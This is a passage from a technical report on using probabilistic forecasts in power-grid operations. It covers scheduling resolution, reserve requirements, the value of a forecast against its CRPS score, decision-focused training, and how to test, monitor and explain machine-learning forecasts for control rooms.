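Half-hour steps save $3,750 in this hour, and quarter-hour steps save another $1,875. Going from quarter-hour to five-minute steps saves only $1,250 more and triples the number of steps. In a flat hour, finer steps save almost nothing.

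An operator can measure this on its own grid by scheduling past days at each resolution and calculating what each schedule would have cost with the actual five-minute net load. The best resolution is the coarsest one at which a finer schedule would not save enough to justify the extra computing time. Mixing resolutions is often better than choosing one. If six of the 36 hours have steep ramps, using quarter-hour steps in those hours and hourly steps elsewhere takes only 54 steps.

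### Why most schedules still use one forecast and a reserve

Most operators schedule power plants for a single forecast and add reserve requirements. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing scheduling software could not use probability forecasts directly. Their 2026 study presents explicit reserve requirements as an advantage because they fit into existing models and don't require optimization over scenarios.

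Time is one constraint. CAISO aims to publish its day-ahead results by 1 p.m., but its report for July shows that it did so on only 53% of days, even though it schedules for a single demand forecast with reserves. Solving for hundreds of scenarios would make the deadline harder to meet.

Scheduling from scenarios also complicates payments. A market operator has to tell each plant what to produce and what it will earn. With a reserve requirement, the software calculates one price for energy and one for reserve. With scenarios, the second stage has a different energy price in each scenario, so a plant may recover its costs on average but lose money in the scenario that occurs. Market rules would have to specify who bears that loss.

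A reserve requirement is also easier to explain and dispute than a stochastic schedule. California's monitoring department, consumer advocates and storage companies could argue over whether the level should be 90% or 75% because it was a single visible number. In a stochastic schedule, the same choice would depend on the scenarios, their probabilities and the assumed cost of shortfalls, and few outsiders could check it.

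Reserve requirements that change with the forecast can provide part of the benefit of stochastic scheduling. They work best when decisions in one hour have little effect on other hours and the grid can deliver reserve where it is needed, and worst with batteries, long ramps and congested lines, all of which are becoming more important. NESO plans control-room tools that would let operators assess several scenarios.

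An operator can also use scenarios without changing the market. It can produce the usual schedule, test it against a few hundred scenarios, and count the hours in which the schedule runs short. In the example with the late front, the test would show the battery empty in about half of the scenarios. The operator could then start the gas plant or require reserve that lasts four hours, and rerun the ordinary scheduling software.

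## Testing the value of the forecast before and during use

Forecast quality is how well the stated probabilities match the outcomes, as measured by scores such as the CRPS. Forecast value is the money an operator saves, or the shortages it avoids, by using one forecast instead of another. Higher quality often, but not always, comes with higher value.

Suppose net load at seven tomorrow evening will be 32,000 MW if a weather front arrives late and 30,000 MW otherwise, and the true chance of a late front is 10%. The plants already scheduled can supply 31,000 MW. The operator can start another 1,000 MW plant for $40,000 or risk a 1,000 MWh shortfall costing $1,000 per MWh. Starting the plant is worthwhile if the chance of a late front exceeds 4%.

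| Stated chance of a late front | Average CRPS | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 180 MW | start the plant | $40,000 |
| 3% | 190 MW | do not start it | $100,000 |
| 20% | 200 MW | start the plant | $40,000 |

The 3% forecast has a better CRPS than the 20% forecast because it is closer to the truth, but it leads to a decision that costs two and a half times as much. If the plant cost $150,000 to start, the 3% forecast would lead to the cheaper decision, because the operator would start the plant only if the stated chance exceeded 15%. The value of a forecast therefore depends on the decision it is used for.

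Raeth and Ludwig (2025) point out in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* that choosing the CRPS amounts to assuming a particular cost structure. Since the CRPS averages the pinball loss over all quantile levels, it suits a group of users whose ratios of reserve cost to shortfall cost are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A grid operator's ratio, however, is usually close to 0.

Raeth and Ludwig compared the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble with a machine learning model, ArchesWeatherGen. The two models' temperature forecasts for 15 days ahead had similar CRPS. But in simulated decisions about protecting crops from frost, using the machine learning model's forecasts led to costs between 15% lower and 11% higher than using the ensemble's, depending mainly on the temperature at which the crop dies. In simulated wind power dispatch, the differences were small. They suggest this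 is because the dispatch decision depends on the whole range of outcomes, and errors are penalized about equally across it. Reserve decisions depend on the upper tail, so they are probably closer to the frost case.

They also compare the cost a forecast leads its user to expect with the cost the user actually pays. In the earlier example of an overconfident model with a good CRPS, the operator would expect to pay $4,951 for the hour but would pay $8,919 on average. An operator can calculate this gap from its own records.

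### Training on cost

Decision-focused training, also called value-oriented forecasting, replaces the usual score with the cost of the decision. The model makes a forecast, optimization software chooses a schedule, and the actual outcome determines the cost. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce that cost, which requires calculating how the cost responds to a small change in the forecast. In a dispatch problem, the optimization provides this as a price, such as $50 per MW if one more MW of predicted wind would cut the scheduled fuel cost by $50. Unit commitment is harder because a small change in the forecast usually has no effect on which plants are started, but occasionally starts another one.

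For the simple reserve rule, training with the pinball loss at the right level is already decision-focused, because that loss is equivalent to the operator's cost. Training directly on cost can improve on this where the cost also depends on congested lines, ramps and start-ups. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) notes that such constraints make the relationship between forecast errors and costs nonlinear and dependent on context. Training on cost can also help a model that is too simple to be accurate everywhere, by making it accurate in the hours that matter most.

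Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth (2025), in *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment*, consider it unlikely that grid operators will soon schedule plants from scenarios. Operators can keep software that accepts only one number and still add a safety margin by using a deliberately biased point forecast.

### A dispatch test on two European grids

Manoharan (2026), in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, tested training on cost and the value of dependence between places on two simulated grids. One has nine zones, each a country in or near central-western Europe, and the other has four zones within Germany. On the nine-zone grid, the lines from Germany to France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Poland were full in nearly all of the roughly 7,500 test hours.

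In the training test, a neural network predicted the mean and standard deviation of renewable output for each zone. The operator committed to the mean minus one standard deviation, then paid 80 cost units for each unit of shortfall and 5 for each unit of surplus. Manoharan trained one version on the energy score and another on the resulting cost.

| Grid and conditions | Cost reduction from training on cost |
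|---|---|
| Four German zones | 2.82% |
| Nine countries | 3.31% |
| Nine countries, twice the wind and solar output | 5.19% |
| Nine countries, twice the shortfall penalty | 2.76% |
| Nine countries, both doubled | 4.55% |

On the German grid, the version trained on cost was cheaper to use than the version trained on the energy score, even though its energy score was 18.5% worse. But the comparison probably overstates the benefit of training on cost. Manoharan always set the commitment one standard deviation below the forecast mean, which is the 16% quantile of a normal forecast, whatever the penalties were. Training on cost could adjust the mean and standard deviation until this fixed rule gave a cheap commitment, while training on the score could not. An operator might get part of the saving simply by choosing a better quantile from an ordinary forecast.

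To test links between places, Manoharan used a simple forecast that repeats the previous hour and built 20 scenarios from its past errors. One set kept the errors of all zones from the same hour together. The other shuffled each zone's errors separately, so a large error in Germany might appear beside a small error in France from another day. Both sets had exactly the same marginal distributions.

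Keeping the real links reduced dispatch cost by less than 0.5% when errors were of realistic size. The largest reduction was 0.64%, with three times today's wind and solar output and errors inflated eightfold. That reduction fell to 0.21% with 200 scenarios. In the same extreme case, dispatch cost was 0.9% higher with scenarios from a Gaussian copula than with scenarios that had no links, possibly because the copula underestimates how often zones run short at the same time.

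These results are consistent with the earlier examples, in which correlation greatly changed the reserve needed. Manoharan expected weak correlations between zones, of about 0.1 to 0.3, and the main test schedules one hour at a time, without unit commitment or reserve purchases. An extension to four hours added ramp limits but drew each hour's errors separately, so it didn't test the correlations between hours that matter for a battery. Manoharan also cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which forecasting locations jointly saved up to 1.66 percentage points, though their joint model may also have had better marginal distributions.

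### Combining two forecasts by their value

Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth consider an operator that buys forecasts from two providers and needs one number for unit commitment. They look for forecast weights that add up to one and minimize the combined cost of the day-ahead schedule and the real-time corrections. Their method, progressive hedging, first finds the best weights for each past day separately. It then averages them and solves each day again with a penalty for departing from the average, repeating both steps until the weights are the same for every day.

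The main test uses the IEEE 24-bus system, a standard model grid, with six offshore wind farms of 400 MW. The two forecasts come from different weather models. Only wind is uncertain, and each MWh of lost supply costs $25,000. The table shows the average daily cost after training on a year of data.

| How the weights were chosen | Weight of the first forecast | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast only | 1 | $1,847,033 |
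| Second forecast only | 0 | $1,852,131 |
| By past errors | 0.483 | $1,840,149 |
| Plain average | 0.500 | $1,814,656 |
| By cost | 0.502 | $1,806,985 |
| By cost, with on/off decisions relaxed in training | 0.495 | $1,805,192 |

The paper's main saving of 1.8% is measured against weights based on past errors. Against the plain average, it is only about 0.4%, and even that is doubtful. The plain average costs more than the weights just below and above it, so the cost doesn't change smoothly. A few discrete start-up decisions, each with expensive lost supply, could cause such jumps, as could small inaccuracies in the optimization. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the test year was separate from the training year.

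When Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth left the power lines out of the day-ahead problem during training, using the resulting forecast weights cost $2,139 to $5,666 a day more than using the plain average of the forecasts. Training weights on the wrong cost model can therefore be worse than not training them. On a model of the Polish grid with 2,736 nodes, the first provider's forecast had a weight of 0.002 with a month of training data and 0.643 with a year. These weights beat the plain average by 1.0% and 0.5% respectively, so the data hardly determine the best weights. Neither provider's forecast comes from a transformer, and Manoharan describes the network in the dispatch test only as a neural scenario generator.

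### Objections to training on cost

A forecast trained to minimize the cost of a decision depends on that decision and on the prices used in training. In California's dispute over the imbalance reserve, the parties disagreed about what a shortfall costs. If that estimate changes, a user with a calibrated predictive distribution can read off a different quantile, but a model trained on the old cost must be retrained.

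A forecast trained on decision cost can also mislead people who use it for other purposes. *DFF* (2025), which proposes a way to limit the bias this training introduces, warns that the predictions can lose their physical meaning. A demand forecast raised by 800 MW to make the schedule safer is too high for anyone planning maintenance or fuel purchases, and a second department might add its own margin on top.

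Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, found that training a price forecast on battery trading profit leaves the general price level poorly determined. A battery that ends the day with as much energy as it started with earns money from price differences, so the general level hardly affects its schedule. In their data from India, the forecast level was wrong by about 2,450 rupees per MWh after short training and 430 after longer training, in a market where the price cap was 10,000 rupees for most of the period. A factory using the forecast to budget for electricity would notice this error, even though the battery's owner might not.

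The bias can also hurt the intended user if software later adjusts the forecast. Suppose prices will be 5 and 10, a trade costs 4, and the forecast is 7 and 14. The battery trades and earns 1. If the software first cuts the forecast to a price cap of 10, the forecast error shrinks, but the predicted difference falls to 3 and the battery stays idle. Over 1,158 days, a plain average of three statistical forecasts earned more than each of the five versions trained on decisions, beating the best of them by about 0.7% of the profit possible with perfect foresight.

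*Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) adds that if the model can represent the true relationship, ordinary training may learn it from less data than training on cost, which discards information about errors that didn't affect the decision. Training on cost also takes more computing time, roughly 5 to 40 times as much in Manoharan's test, and learning just two weights took about 20 hours in the Polish case.

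For most operators, it makes sense to train the model for calibrated quantiles first, then choose which quantile to use based on cost. Training the model directly on cost is worth trying if it still saves money compared with that approach.

### Accepting a new forecast

An operator can test a candidate forecast in six steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Backtest with the information available at the time.** A forecast issued at noon can't use a weather forecast that arrives at 12:30, or meter readings that the operator corrected a week later. The test needs archived weather forecasts with the right lead time. An operator without an archive should start one at once.

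2. **Rule out test data that the model saw in pretraining.** Many grids publish their demand, so a foundation model may have trained on the very days in the test. The safest test period begins after the release of the model's weights. Failing that, the operator can use unpublished data, although a model that has seen a neighbouring grid may still have learned about the same heatwave.

3. **Compare the candidate with the current method and a simple baseline.** All methods should have the same inputs, where they can use them, and the same chance to tune their margins. The baselines should include a plain average of the forecasts the operator already has, which did well in both of the preceding studies that included one.

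4. **Replay the decision.** For each past day, the operator runs its reserve rule or scheduling software on each forecast, then applies the actual net load. It records the total cost, the number of shortfalls, their size and the worst case. Rare shortfalls make the average cost noisy. In the example with a 95% reserve and an expected cost of $8,251 for the hour, chance typically shifts the average over 365 independent evenings by about $520. Comparing the methods on the same days removes part of this noise.

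5. **Run the forecast in parallel.** The model runs live for some months, ideally including a summer and a winter peak, while the control room continues to act on the old method. This exposes late data, missing inputs and software failures that a backtest can't reproduce.

6. **Fix limits and a fallback before anyone acts on the forecast.** The operator needs written rules for when to reject a forecast, for example if it arrives late, lacks a weather input or asks for an implausible amount of reserve. It should also decide which method takes over and who can order the switch. California's reserve regression, which could give requirements of hundreds of thousands of megawatts without caps, shows why such limits are necessary.

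Britain's reserve model went through several of these steps. In its 2023 progress report, NESO found that the model recommended 380 MW less upward reserve than the existing method and followed the accepted level of risk more closely. NESO planned to run the model in "shadow mode" (a parallel run) so that staff could examine the results and comment.

ESO (2024), NESO's predecessor, then set out plans to introduce a new product, Balancing Reserve, in stages. It would start by buying a fixed 400 MW in each direction, move to a fixed profile over the day, and only later base the requirement on the model. The model's recommendations stay between 400 and 4,000 MW. The older method, a table of reserve levels revised twice a year from three years of data, would be a natural fallback.

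NESO's *Regional Dynamic Reserve Setting* (October 2024) described dynamic reserve setting as not yet part of normal business. National Grid ESO's *Balancing Reserve Requirements Medium term forecast*, an undated data page, indicates that the published Balancing Reserve requirements now come from the model. It warns that the figures for later days leave out detailed wind and solar data and are only a rough guide.

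### Monitoring the forecast in use

A running count of exceedances can show when calibration has deteriorated. Suppose the operator counts the evenings when net load at 7 p.m. exceeds the forecast's 95% quantile, and restarts the count every 60 days. A calibrated forecast gives three exceedances per period on average. The operator sets an alarm to go off if the count reaches eight within a period.

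| Actual chance of exceedance | Expected count in 60 days | Chance of an alarm in 60 days | Chance of an alarm in six periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 6 | 25% | 82% |
| 15% | 9 | 70% | over 99% |

The alarm detects large faults within a few months but takes longer to detect a doubling of the risk. A lower alarm level would detect problems sooner, but if it were set at six exceedances, even a perfect forecast would trigger the alarm in 8% of periods. These figures assume that evenings are independent, so heatwaves will cause more false alarms than the table shows. The count uses the 95% quantile even if reserve depends on a higher one, because outcomes exceed higher quantiles too rarely for quick detection.

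Too few exceedances mean the operator is paying for unnecessary reserve. A calibrated forecast has only a 0.2% chance of no exceedances in 120 evenings, so a run with none should also prompt a review.

Monitoring a forecast's inputs can reveal a problem earlier than monitoring outcomes. NESO's project includes software that checks whether inputs and forecast errors have drifted from their earlier patterns. If rooftop solar capacity has grown well beyond its range in the training data, an engineer can investigate before the exceedances accumulate.

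After each extreme event, the operator should review the forecast whether or not the alarm has sounded. The operator needs the forecast exactly as issued, its inputs and the quantile level at which the outcome fell, and should separate errors in the weather forecast from errors in the model's response to the weather. If the operator cut off customers, it should add their estimated demand to the metered demand, which alone would make the forecast look too high. One outcome above the 99% quantile doesn't prove a fault, because a calibrated forecast for one hour of the day should have three or four such outcomes a year.

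The operator should treat an updated model as a new one, even if the supplier keeps the name. It should fix the version in use, record it with every forecast, and repeat the backtest and a short parallel run before switching to a new version. It should also refit any recalibration, restart the exceedance count and keep the old version ready. Except for urgent repairs, it should not introduce updates just before the season of highest risk.

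### Explanations for the control room

Engineers in a control room have to judge within minutes whether to trust an unusual recommendation. Britain's control room requires a reason for every reserve recommendation. In one example from ESO, the recommendation for around noon on a stormy day is about 700 MW above the average because of strong, gusty wind and an uncertain solar forecast.

The SHAP values behind these explanations average the effect of adding an input over all combinations of the other inputs. Suppose a model predicts 9,000 MW with no inputs, 9,300 MW with temperature alone, 8,200 MW with the holiday calendar alone and 8,400 MW with both. Temperature adds 300 MW when it comes first and 200 MW when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 250 MW. The calendar's value is −850 MW by the same calculation. The two values sum to −600 MW, which is the difference between the prediction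 with both inputs and the prediction with none.

Most models can't run without some of their inputs, so software that explains their forecasts has to fill the gaps with many random values from past data, which is slow. Hertel, Nikoltchovska and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* by using models that accept shorter histories and missing covariates. They explained forecasts from Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS for TransnetBW, a transmission operator in south-west Germany. Four periods of past demand and three covariates (holidays, temperature and sunshine) make seven groups of inputs, which can be included or left out in 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Running all of them took about five seconds for Chronos-2 and six minutes for TabPFN-TS.

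Past demand accounted for 89% of the total effect in Chronos-2. The covariates mattered mainly on particular days. On 7 January 2025, the first working day after the Christmas holidays, the calendar raised the forecast but the previous day's low demand reduced it, and the forecast was too low. An engineer who saw this breakdown of effects could recognize the problem and correct for it.

Chronos-2 had an average error of 156 MW when given covariates but no training on this grid, compared with 150 MW for a transformer trained on almost nine years of the operator's data. All the models were given reconstructed past weather instead of weather forecasts, so errors in operation would be larger.

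Hertel and colleagues explained only the median forecast. An engineer deciding how much reserve to hold also needs to know why the forecast range is wide, which would require explaining the distance between the median and a high quantile. The researchers judged the explanations by whether they matched known effects, such as higher demand on colder winter days, not by whether they helped engineers make better decisions. A plausible explanation also doesn't show that the forecast is calibrated.

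The EU AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. That category probably excludes a forecast that only advises on reserves, but it could include one that automatically triggers protective action. The Act originally applied its duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so operators should check which date applies.
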